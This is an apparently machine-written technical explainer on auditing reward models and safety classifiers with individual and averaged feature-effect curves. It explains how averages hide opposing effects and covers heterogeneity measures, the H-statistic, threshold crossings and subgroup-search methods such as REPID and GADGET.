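# How reward models and safety classifiers respond differently to the same input feature, and how averages hide it

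## Reward models, safety classifiers and the two kinds of curve

Reward models and safety classifiers are both scorers, meaning machine-learning models that map an input to a number. A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and AI developers use the scores to train chatbots. A safety classifier estimates how likely a text is to break a content policy, and the operator of a chatbot or website uses the estimate to decide whether to block the text.

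Reward models and safety classifiers output a score without an explanation. To understand the score, an auditor usually changes one property of a text, such as its length or the social group it mentions, and measures how the score changes. Doing this for many texts and averaging the results gives a single curve. That curve can be flat even when the scores of individual texts change a lot, because the increases and decreases cancel out. Statisticians check for this with two plots, one showing a curve for each example and the other showing the average of those curves.

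### How a reward model gets its scores

Reward models became common through a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually start with an existing language model and add a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The training data consist of pairs. For a given prompt, an annotator compares two responses and picks the better one. Relative judgements of this kind are often easier to obtain than calibrated scores, according to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), and AI evaluators increasingly supply them alongside people. Training then relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their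 scores. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss that training tries to make small is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that the annotator chose $y_c$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

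The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The constant could even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 3 for an answer about tax law and a score of 1 for a poem are therefore not good evidence that the tax answer is better. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. An auditor can still compare two versions of a response to one prompt. A one-point lead multiplies the predicted odds of being chosen by about 2.7, whatever the prompt.

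Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways, both of which Lambert covers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, receives the score as its reward, and becomes more likely to write responses that score well. The second use makes an audit more important, because a feature that raises the score can become more common in the chatbot's writing. Instead of using a separate reward model, some developers prompt a general-purpose language model to act as judge. Such a judge often compares two responses without scoring either, so there is no score to plot.

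### How a safety classifier reaches a decision

A safety classifier learns from texts with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", and outputs a probability. The guardrail classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) have different architectures, but all end in a sigmoid, the same function that appears in the reward model's loss. Other classifiers are language models that write their answer as a word. *TWGuard* (2026) explains how to extract a score from models like Llama Guard, whose first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe". The score is the token's probability if the token is "unsafe", and one minus that probability if it is "safe", so a model that writes "safe" with probability 0.8 gives a score of 0.2.

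The classifier turns the probability into a decision by flagging every text whose score reaches a threshold. The model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus one overall flag. The operator then decides how to respond. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide gives filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer and acting against the account as examples.

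The threshold is a policy choice, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* uses two rules to set it. One maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches) and specificity (the share of harmless texts that it lets through). The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful text, so that the classifier catches every known harmful text. A threshold this low can also flag many harmless texts.

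Some systems have more than two outcomes. The system in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for Bangla, refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if the classifier's uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability of the most likely label, is at least 0.45, and allows it if not. Suppose a prompt has an unsafe score of 0.40 and no other label scores higher. The uncertainty is then 0.60, so the prompt goes to review. Under the study's alternative deployment setting, which has a refusal threshold of 0.35, the system refuses the same prompt.

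A classifier's decision depends on whether its score crosses a threshold, so an auditor needs to know both the starting score and how much a rewrite changes it. With a cut-off of 0.43, a rewrite that moves a text from 0.41 to 0.44 changes the decision, while one that moves a text from 0.70 to 0.95 changes nothing the user would notice. A reward has no such threshold, so an auditor of a reward model can ignore the starting value and study only the change.

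Some classifiers produce hardly any intermediate scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons before its verdict. The label-only guard is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence tracks its accuracy, while 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores are at zero or one. Operators usually run such systems at a low false-positive rate to avoid blocking ordinary traffic, and at a 1% rate the reasoning guard keeps about a tenth of its recall. Such a score stays constant as the text changes and then jumps. Because the jump comes at different points for different texts, the average over many texts can rise gradually even though no single text's score does.

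### What counts as a feature of a text

A feature of a text is any property that someone can measure or change, such as the number of words, the tone, the use of bullet points or the group that a sentence names. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use the word "feature" for patterns of internal activity, which they extract with sparse autoencoders, but the curves below concern properties of the input.

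Measuring a feature and changing it can give different answers. To measure length, an auditor counts the words in ten thousand existing responses and plots score against word count. The plot may rise because the reward model favours length itself, or because the longer responses contain more facts or answer prompts that attract higher scores for other reasons. To change length, the auditor takes one response, writes a longer version and scores it again. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *RewardExplainer*. They add a behaviour to the lower-scoring of two responses, remove it from the higher-scoring one, and check whether the reward rises in the first case and falls in the second. They try to hold the remaining content constant, which is hard with text because a longer answer usually says something extra.

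Jerome Friedman's *Greedy function approximation* (2001), the paper that introduced the average curve, draws much the same distinction for tabular data. It describes two ways to summarise how a model's output depends on a variable. The first averages the outputs of the cases that happen to have a given value. The second, which the average curve uses, sets the variable to that value in every case and then averages the outputs. Friedman warned that the first can show apparent effects that come only from the variable's association with other inputs.

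### Drawing the curves

Write $f$ for the scorer, $s$ for the value of the feature under study and $c_i$ for everything else about example $i$. The individual curve of that example is

$$f_i(s) = f(s, c_i),$$

that is, the scores this one example receives as the feature varies and the rest stays fixed. The average curve over $N$ examples is

$$\bar{f}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(s),$$

the mean height of the individual curves at each value of the feature. The literature calls the first an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve and the second partial dependence. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) also treats an individual curve as a "ceteris paribus" plot, after the Latin for "other things equal".

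The drawing procedure is mechanical:

1. Choose an example, such as one prompt with one response.
2. Choose a grid of feature values, such as 50, 150 and 300 words.
3. Give the example the first grid value, leave the rest of it alone, and score the result.
4. Repeat for the other grid values and join the points. This is the individual curve.
5. Do the same for every other example.
6. At each grid value, take the mean of the scores and join the means. This is the average curve.

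The table applies these steps to three invented responses, each to a different prompt. Response A answers a simple sum, response B explains how vaccines work and response C is a polite refusal. The numbers are reward scores.

| | 50 words | 150 words | 300 words | Change from 50 to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Response B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | +1.8 |
| Response C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
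| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Length hardly affects this reward model's score for response C, but it matters for responses A and B. For response A, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap of 1.8 points into a probability of 0.86 that the short version beats the long one. For response B, the probability is also 0.86, but in favour of the long version. A developer who used these scores to pick responses would get short answers to sums and long explanations of vaccines. That may be exactly what users want, but the flat average in the bottom row hides the pattern whether or not it is desirable.

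The rows' curves also start at different heights. For a reward model, comparing those heights across prompts gives little information, and auditors can remove the differences by subtracting each curve's starting value, which gives a centred curve.

With a classifier, the auditor can plot either the probability or the log-odds, which is the number that goes into the sigmoid. The widely used Python library scikit-learn allows both, as its guide *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* explains. One extra unit of log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.02 only to about 0.05. The same change in a feature can therefore shift the classifier's output equally for two texts on one scale and very differently on the other. Log-odds are closer to what the network computes, but the threshold is applied to the probability.

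The procedure can also produce inputs that hardly ever occur, such as a 300-word answer to a simple sum. According to scikit-learn's documentation, both plots assume the feature is independent of the other inputs, and the method creates absurd data points when it is not. The scores at those points are real, but they describe the scorer's behaviour on responses that few people would write.

A more practical limit is the amount of work involved. Each example has to be scored at every grid value, so 500 responses at ten lengths need 5,000 scorings. Creating each new input takes only one overwritten cell in tabular data, but with text, a person or a program has to write each version before it can be scored.

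### Where the plots come from

Friedman offered the average curve as a way to examine any "black box" prediction method. Friedman wrote that the way a prediction depends on one variable will generally vary with the values of the others, and that the average is a useful summary if that variation is not too strong. The paper suggested checking this by computing the function for a few randomly selected cases and comparing the results with the average. The functions for these cases are individual curves, though Friedman did not call them that. Friedman treated them as an additional diagnostic, and the plots in the paper show averages.

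*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) made the individual curves the main display. A first preprint appeared in 2013, and the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics* published the paper in 2015. Its algorithm draws one curve per observation and uses every observed value of the feature as the grid, which takes a million predictions for 1,000 observations. A dot on each curve marks the observation's actual value, so readers can see how far the rest of the curve strays from the data. The average curve is then easy to compute, since it is the mean of the individual curves. The scikit-learn documentation recommends drawing the two together, because the average is hard to make out among many individual lines.

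*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes an early interactive tool from Google that showed both kinds of curve. Users could pick one data point and see its predictions at ten evenly spaced values of a numeric feature, with a horizontal line at the classification threshold. A "global" version averaged the predictions over the whole dataset. The paper calls both partial dependence plots, so readers cannot always tell from the name which curve they are looking at. In the paper's demonstration, a neural network predicted from census data whether a person had a high income. Raising one person's capital gains from 3,411 to 20,000 dollars moved the score from 0.336 to 0.991, above the threshold of 0.5.

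In one of their case studies, a researcher at a large technology company opened the tool on a model already in production and found that the curve for one feature was flat for every data point they tried. The researcher had expected the feature to matter a good deal, but a bug was keeping it from reaching the model at all. A flat average would have been consistent with this bug, but also with strong effects in opposite directions that cancel out. The individual curves distinguished the two cases, because they would not have been flat if strong effects were cancelling.

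The tool does not draw these plots for images or for fields in which every value is unique. Free text values are usually unique, so an auditor of a language scorer first has to define a feature and find a way to vary it. This may partly explain why no published audit appears to draw both curves for a language reward model or a trained safety classifier. The evidence on such scorers comes from studies that used related methods, many of which report only averages.

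Differences between curves do not always reflect real differences in the world. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cautions that apparent differences between patients can come from noise, overfitting or limited data. How much this matters depends on whether the auditor wants to understand the fitted model or the process that generated the data, a distinction drawn by Goldstein and colleagues. Differences in the fitted model determine its future predictions, whatever their origin. An audit of a scorer mostly concerns the fitted model. If a quirk in the training data leads a classifier to treat a phrase as dangerous in one kind of sentence and harmless in another, the classifier will still block the wrong people.

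## What follows mathematically from averaging

At every feature value, the slope of the average curve is the mean of the individual curves' slopes. Averaging keeps that mean but discards the variation around it. The more the feature's effect differs between examples, the more variation is lost.

### Parallel curves and interactions

A scorer is additive in a feature if its output splits into one part that depends only on the feature and another that depends only on everything else:

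$$f(s,c) = g(s) + h(c).$$

The curves of individual examples are parallel exactly when the scorer is additive in the feature, meaning $f(s,c) = g(s) + h(c)$. If the scorer is additive, the curves of examples $i$ and $j$ differ by $h(c_i) - h(c_j)$, which does not depend on $s$. Conversely, if every curve differs from a reference curve $f(s,c_0)$ by an amount $d(c)$ that does not depend on $s$, then $f(s,c) = f(s,c_0) + d(c)$, which has the additive form.

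If the curves differ in shape, the feature's effect depends on something else in the input. Statisticians call this an interaction. A reward model that adds 0.3 points for a polite closing line on every prompt is additive in politeness. If it instead adds 0.5 points when the user has a complaint and subtracts 0.1 when the user wants code, politeness interacts with the type of request.

Goldstein and colleagues used simulated data to demonstrate the case where the individual curves are parallel. The outcome was the square of one variable plus a second variable plus noise, and they fitted a model that could include an interaction between the two variables. The individual curves were the same parabola at different heights, so the model had fitted almost no interaction. The average curve alone could not have shown this, because curves of very different shapes can also average to a parabola.

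### Two explanations for a flat average

A flat average curve can come from no effect or from effects that cancel, as the table of three responses in the previous section shows. The spread of the individual slopes distinguishes the two cases.

Consider a constructed example with 100 prompts. For 60 of them, the reward rises by 0.5 points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) added to the response. For the other 40, it falls by 0.75 points. The mean slope is

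$$0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0,$$

and the standard deviation of the slopes is

$$\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5^2 + 0.4 \times 0.75^2} = \sqrt{0.375} \approx 0.61.$$

A reward model that ignored length would have the same mean slope, but a standard deviation of 0.

Lengthening a response from 100 to 500 tokens adds 2 points in the larger group and subtracts 3 points in the smaller one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the long version beats the short one with probability 0.88 in the larger group and loses with probability 0.95 in the smaller group. A developer who always keeps the higher-scoring version would keep the long one for 60 prompts and the short one for 40. Counting wins would therefore show a preference for length, while averaging the score changes would show none.

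The same cancellation occurred in a model that Goldstein and colleagues fitted to a clinical trial, in which 156 people with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average curve for treatment was flat, but the predicted difference between the treatments for individual patients ranged from −3 to +3 points on a depression scale, almost 20% of the observed range of outcomes. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug. These differences were predicted, not measured, because each patient received only one treatment.

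Individual curves show the cancellation but do not explain it. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) gives a simulated case in which some curves bend upwards and others downwards, so that their average is close to zero, and notes that the overlapping curves do not show how the model combines its inputs. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) note in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that the curves also do not identify which other feature is responsible.

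### Measuring heterogeneity

To summarise the differences in shape with one number, an auditor first has to remove the differences in height. One way is to subtract from each curve its own mean over the grid $s_1, \dots, s_M$:

$$\tilde f_i(s) = f_i(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} f_i(s_k).$$

Heterogeneity is then the variance of these centred curves around their average $\mu(s)$, taken over all examples and grid values:

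$$V = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big(\tilde f_i(s_k) - \mu(s_k)\big)^2.$$

Herbinger and colleagues prove that after this centring, the spread of the curves depends only on interactions that involve the feature. In one of their examples, the function is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2$, with each variable drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Before centring, the curves for $x_1$ differ partly because of $x_3$, which doesn't change the effect of $x_1$. Subtracting each curve's mean removes $x_2 + x_3$ and leaves $x_1 + x_1x_2$. The average of the centred curves is $x_1$, so they deviate from it only by the interaction $x_1x_2$.

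In the example with 100 prompts, if the grid runs from 100 to 500 tokens in steps of 100, $V$ is 0.75 and its square root, in reward points, is 0.87. Centring each curve at its starting value, as in the previous section, would give a square root of 1.5 because the lines would spread out from the left edge of the plot. Both versions are zero when the curves are parallel, but an auditor comparing two features has to use the same version for both.

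*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) uses a different summary. It computes the standard deviation of each curve along the grid, which measures how much that example's score moves, and then takes the mean and spread of these values across examples. In the constructed example, the mean is 0.85 points, which correctly shows that length matters. The spread is less useful here because a standard deviation has no sign. If half the curves rose and half fell at the same rate, every curve would have the same standard deviation and the spread would be zero.

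### The error of a single curve

Heterogeneity also measures how badly one curve represents many. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proves this for a region, meaning a subgroup of inputs that a readable rule picks out, such as "prompts that ask for code". Suppose an auditor wants a single curve $q(s)$ to stand in for every centred curve in the region. Its mean squared error splits into two parts:

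$$\text{error}(q) = V + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big(\mu(s_k) - q(s_k)\big)^2.$$

The cross term is zero because, at each feature value, the deviations of the individual curves from their mean sum to zero. The second part cannot be negative and is zero only when $q$ is the average curve. The average curve is therefore the best single curve by this measure, and its error is exactly $V$.

In the constructed example, no single curve fits better than the flat line, which is typically wrong by 0.87 points. If a rule separates the 60 prompts from the 40, each group has zero heterogeneity, and a single line fits it perfectly. Algorithms that search for such rules are therefore designed to reduce $V$.

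The equality holds only if the feature is independent of the other inputs within the region. An audit that scores every example at every grid value meets this condition by design, because each length occurs equally often with each prompt. But the error then also includes the unrealistic combinations mentioned earlier.

*Interpretability-by-Design* also derives a bound for a model that uses one curve per feature and region. The model's squared error is at most the number of features times the sum of their heterogeneities, with each region weighted by its share of the data. This bound needs the stronger assumptions that the original scorer splits into one contribution per feature, each of which may involve interactions, and that the curves are fitted without error. In a simulation from the same paper, the outcome includes the product of a function of $x_2$ and a function of $x_3$ that is positive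 as often as it is negative. The single curve for $x_2$ is nearly flat, and a model with one curve per feature explains 53% of the variance, compared with 97% for a model that also includes pairwise interactions.

### The H-statistic

An older and widely used measure comes from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It tests how far a model departs from the additive form. Let $F$ be the scorer's output, $F_j$ the average curve for feature $j$, and $F_{\setminus j}$ the average output as a function of all the other features, each shifted to have a mean of zero. The statistic for feature $j$ is the square root of

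$$H_j^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big(F(x_i) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_{\setminus j}(x_{i\setminus j})\big)^2}{\sum_i F(x_i)^2}.$$

The numerator is what remains of the output after subtracting the two additive parts, and the denominator is the output's total variation. If the feature has no interactions, $H_j$ is zero. A second version compares the joint effect of two features with the sum of their separate effects, so it can identify which pairs interact.

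The statistic measures the strength of an interaction, but not its direction, its shape, or which examples are involved. Reversing every slope in the constructed example would leave it unchanged. The statistic also depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons. Suppose each length occurs equally often with each prompt. If all 100 prompts have the same mean score, $H_j$ is 1. If the mean scores instead have a standard deviation of 2 points, $H_j$ falls to 0.40, even though length affects the scores in the same way.

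A small denominator causes the opposite problem. When two features have almost no joint effect, small fluctuations in the numerator can produce a high value (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021, *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*). This may explain a simulation in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), where the pairwise statistic missed the true interaction and gave the highest values to two pairs of features that had no influence on the outcome. Inglis and colleagues use only the numerator, averaged over the data, which keeps the result in the units of the score.

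There is no agreed value at which an interaction counts as strong, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), and the statistic can exceed 1. Friedman and Popescu address this by estimating what values would arise by chance. They fit a model without interactions, generate artificial datasets from it, and retrain the full model on each one. Their illustration used ten such runs. Doing the same for a large reward model would require ten more training runs, and the auditor often has no access to the training data.

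### Log-odds and probabilities

The amount of heterogeneity depends on the scale of the score. Suppose a classifier is additive in log-odds, and a feature adds one unit to the log-odds of every text. That unit raises a probability of 0.50 much more than one of 0.02, so the curves are parallel in log-odds but not in probabilities. This is because the slope in probability equals the slope in log-odds times $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

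Psychologists face the same issue when they model yes-or-no answers. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes that two factors can be additive on one scale and interact on another, so changing the scale can remove some interactions. But switching between log-odds and probability cannot remove an interaction in which some curves rise and others fall, as in the length example. The sigmoid always increases, so when a text's log-odds rise, its probability rises too.

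The average curve is less robust because its direction can depend on whether the effect is measured in log-odds or probability. If one text's log-odds rise from −4 to −3 and another's fall from 0 to −0.5, the mean log-odds rise by 0.25. But the probabilities move from 0.018 to 0.047 and from 0.50 to 0.38, so the mean probability falls by about 0.05.

Inglis and colleagues followed the convention of using log-odds for classifiers, for both average curves and the H-statistic. Goldstein and colleagues also used log-odds when they plotted individual curves for a model that predicted diabetes. As the skin-fold measurement increased, the predicted log-odds stayed flat for many people and rose steeply for others. Because these curves were in log-odds, the sigmoid could not have caused the difference. An auditor who plots log-odds can still mark the threshold by converting it to log-odds.

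### Score levels in reward models

As the previous section explained, a preference-trained reward model's training loss does not change if all of a prompt's scores move up or down together. This caused a problem for Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) when they combined several reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. The median or minimum of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own level for a prompt, so they added a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. They also note that scorers trained on labels for single texts, such as toxicity ratings, do not have this problem. The level of a safety classifier's score therefore carries information that the level of a reward model's score may lack.

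The overall level of a reward model's scores on each prompt is arbitrary, and differences in level between prompts can make the model look biased when it is not. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 tokens, both with a reward of 0, and another has responses of 400 and 500 tokens, both with a reward of 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, yet a regression line through all four points rises by 0.9 points per 100 tokens. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a study of how correcting one bias can strengthen another, shows this more generally. Its measure of how strongly a reward depends on a feature changes when each prompt's scores shift, even though the best chatbot under that reward stays the same. The paper therefore also defines a centred measure that these shifts do not affect. For the same reason, an auditor should centre the curves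 within each prompt before comparing them.

When the feature is part of the prompt, every point on a curve belongs to a different prompt and may have its own arbitrary level, so centring one curve is not enough and at least two responses are needed. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives an example in which only a demographic term in the prompt changes and the response stays the same. Model-written responses to prompts with a white user scored 0.331 points higher under that prompt than under the matching prompt with a black user. Responses written for the black user's prompt also scored higher under the white user's prompt, but only by 0.153. The mean of the two gaps, 0.242, is a shift that both sets of responses share, and it has no effect when a developer compares responses to one prompt. Half the difference between the gaps, about 0.09, is a bonus for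 responses written for the prompt in question. This bonus is an interaction, and it can affect training because it changes which response wins.

Reward models also score on different scales. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a mean absolute occupational bias of 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another, and attributes the gap to their scales. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 10 would make $V$ 100 times larger without changing any ranking, so an auditor should standardise the scores before comparing heterogeneity across models.

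In practice, the levels seem to carry some information about quality, even though the preference loss does not require it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to select the top 30% of responses from a pool covering 378 prompts. They then centred the scores by subtracting from each one the prompt's mean score on a separate set of responses. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses. Human raters had given the new responses an average helpfulness of 2.65 to 2.92 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those they replaced. Centring is the right way to compare the shapes of curves, but it can lead to worse selections when a developer ranks responses to different prompts together.

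### Small average shifts near a threshold

A safety classifier applies one threshold to all texts, so the starting level of each curve also matters. In another constructed example, a classifier flags texts that score at least 0.50, and an auditor tests 1,000 harmless texts. Of these, 900 score 0.05, and the other 100, which all mention a particular religion, score 0.45. Rewriting the texts in informal English raises only those 100 scores, to 0.55. The average score rises from 0.09 to 0.10, which would be hard to see on a plot, but the classifier now flags all 100 texts that mention the religion.

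This can happen even when the subgroup is no more sensitive than the other texts. Suppose the rewrite adds 0.4 to the log-odds of all 1,000 texts. The scores of 0.45 still rise to 0.55, but the scores of 0.05 rise to only 0.07. All the newly blocked texts come from the group that started at 0.45, even though the curves are parallel in log-odds and their heterogeneity is zero.

In general, a rewrite that raises a text's score by $\delta_i$ leads to a new flag when the text starts below the threshold $t$ by no more than that amount:

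$$t - \delta_i \le f_i(s_0) < t,$$

where $s_0$ is the original feature value. The number of new flags thus depends on how many texts start just below the threshold as well as on the size of the effect. The overall share of flagged texts can also mislead, because crossings in opposite directions cancel. If 30 texts move above the threshold and 30 others move below it, the share stays the same while 60 decisions change. To find these changes, an auditor needs the uncentred curves with the threshold marked, and a count of the crossings in each direction for each group.

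## Tests on simulated and tabular data

The constructed examples in the previous section assume the auditor already knows how the scorer behaves. In practice, the auditor has only the scores and must work out whether the curves differ in shape and which inputs explain the difference. Researchers have mostly tested methods for this on simulated data, where they choose the true function and can check the answer, and on tabular data such as house prices or criminal records.

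### A simulation with a flat average

Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 points from the function

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0) + \varepsilon.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0)$ equals 1 when $X_3$ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The three inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The researchers then fitted boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

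For each unit increase in $X_2$, $Y$ falls by 5 points when $X_3$ is negative and rises by 5 points when $X_3$ is zero or more. Both cases are equally common, so the average slope is zero. In the fitted model, the average curve for $X_2$ was almost flat, while the individual curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

The average also hides the effect of $X_3$. Moving $X_3$ from just below zero to just above it changes $Y$ by $10X_2$, which ranges from −10 to +10 points and averages to zero. Only $X_1$ has a nonzero average effect in the true function, at 0.4 points over its whole range. An auditor who ranked the three inputs by their average curves would therefore put $X_1$ first, even though it has the least influence on $Y$.

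This case is easy because the opposing effects are large, the noise is small and a single threshold separates the groups. Goldstein and colleagues describe their simulations as deliberately stylised.

### Centred, derivative and coloured plots

Individual curves from real data often overlap so much that no groups are visible. Goldstein and colleagues offer three variants of the plot to help with this, and demonstrate them on a model that predicts the median house price in each Boston census tract. The average curve for home age was mostly flat, perhaps falling slightly.

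The first variant plots centred curves, which the researchers recommend joining at the feature's lowest or highest observed value. In the Boston data, some of these curves rose with age and others fell, and they ended up as much as 14% of the observed price range apart.

A derivative plot shows the slope of each curve instead of its height, and a panel underneath shows the standard deviation of the slopes. If the feature has no interactions, the slope lines coincide and the standard deviation is zero, so the panel shows where along the feature's range the examples' slopes diverge. In the Boston data, the slopes were close to zero for ages below about 60, but above 60 some were positive and others negative. In the simulation, the panel showed the interaction involving $X_3$ between −0.025 and 0.025, around the true threshold of zero.

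Derivative plots need closely spaced feature values, so an auditor who has scored each response at only three lengths can compare neighbouring lengths but cannot estimate a slope at each point. Goldstein and colleagues also smooth each curve before computing its slope, which would blur a sudden jump. Jumps matter for safety classifiers like the reasoning guard described earlier, whose scores are nearly all zero or one.

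The third variant colours each curve by the value of a second feature. In tracts where homes had more rooms than the median, the predicted price tended to rise with age, and in the other tracts it tended to fall. A neural network that predicted the quality of 5,000 Portuguese white wines showed a similar pattern. The average curve rose steadily with pH, but mainly because of the wines with a high alcohol content. For many wines with less alcohol, the predicted quality fell as pH increased, at least over the range that contained data.

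Colouring works only if the auditor picks the right second feature. With 50 candidates, the auditor would have to judge 50 plots by eye.

### Searching for the subgroup with REPID

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, automated this search. Their method looks for a rule that divides the examples into groups with similar curves:

1. Score every example at every grid value, and subtract from each curve its own mean.
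2. Compute the heterogeneity $V$ from the previous section for each region, but without dividing by the number of points. At the start, all examples belong to one region.
3. Try every possible split on every other feature, such as "more than four prior offences", and compute the same sum using a separate average for each of the two new groups.
4. Keep the split with the smallest total.
5. Repeat the search within each group until a stopping rule applies.

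The user can stop the search at a maximum number of levels or a minimum group size. The user can also require each split to achieve at least a set fraction, such as 15%, of the previous split's improvement.

The researchers tested REPID on 500 simulated points, with six inputs and a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The slope of the output with respect to $x_2$ depended on two of the other inputs:

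| Slope for $x_2$ | $x_3 = 0$ | $x_3 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > 0$ | 16 | 0 |
| $x_1 \le 0$ | 8 | −8 |

All four combinations are equally likely, so the mean slope is 4 and the variance of the slopes is 80. Dividing the examples by $x_3$ leaves a variance of 16 in each group, which removes 80% of the heterogeneity. Dividing by $x_1$ first would remove only 20%. With a perfect model, the algorithm should therefore split on $x_3$ first and then, within each group, on $x_1$. REPID made the same splits on the fitted forest. The split on $x_3$ removed 83.5% of the heterogeneity and the splits on $x_1$ removed a further 14%, for a total of 97.5%. REPID did not split on any of the three irrelevant inputs.

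A harder simulation had ten inputs, five of which interacted with the feature of interest in more complicated ways. Over 30 repetitions, REPID identified only true interactions. The H-statistic, the older measure of interaction strength, missed one of the true interactions in most runs with one of the two models.

On real data, the regions can be easy to read. For passengers of the *Titanic*, the average curve for the predicted chance of survival fell until about age 20 and then levelled off. REPID split the passengers into regions by sex, passenger class and fare, because the effect of age depended on them. The predicted chance stayed high at all ages for women who were in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, it dropped steeply between infancy and the age of 20 to 30. The regions removed 64% of the heterogeneity, so their average curves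 still hid about a third of the differences between passengers in the effect of age.

### Why clustering the curves first can mislead

A more obvious approach is to group similar curves first and look for an explanation afterwards. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) clusters the curves by their slopes, then finds the single yes-or-no split that best separates each cluster from the remaining curves. Finally, it merges clusters whose splits use the same feature and direction and nearly the same cut-off.

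The clustering step does not test whether a simple rule can describe the groups it produces. In the simulation with four slopes, no single split can isolate the examples with a slope of 16, because membership in that group depends on both $x_1$ and $x_3$. An example can also satisfy the rules for several clusters, or for none.

VINE's results also depend on the number of clusters. When Herbinger and colleagues ran it on this simulation with two clusters, it divided the curves sensibly by $x_3$. With five clusters, which the merging step reduced to three, two of the final groups still contained curves of clearly different shapes. An auditor who saw only each group's average curve would again have missed the differences hidden by averaging, though on a smaller scale. REPID avoids this problem because it considers only groups that a rule can describe, and measures how similar the curves are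 in each.

### GADGET and several features at once

REPID handles one feature at a time, so an auditor could get one set of regions for length and another for tone. GADGET, which Herbinger and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for a single set of regions that works for several features. At each step, it adds up the heterogeneity of all the features under study and chooses the split that reduces the total most. The user decides which features to study and which ones the splitting rules may use. A feature with very large heterogeneity can dominate the total, so an auditor should check how much each feature's heterogeneity falls.

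GADGET also works with other effect plots, including plots of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it. Shapley values split an interaction's effect between the features involved, so in one simulation their regional curves were half as steep as the average curves.

Searching over many features can produce splits on the wrong ones. To limit this, Herbinger and colleagues propose a filter called PINT. It shuffles the outcomes in the training data, retrains the model and measures each feature's heterogeneity. It repeats this 100 or 200 times and keeps a feature only if its heterogeneity in the original model exceeds that in 95% of the shuffled runs. The researchers call PINT a detection procedure rather than a formal test because shuffled data represent only one of many situations without interactions.

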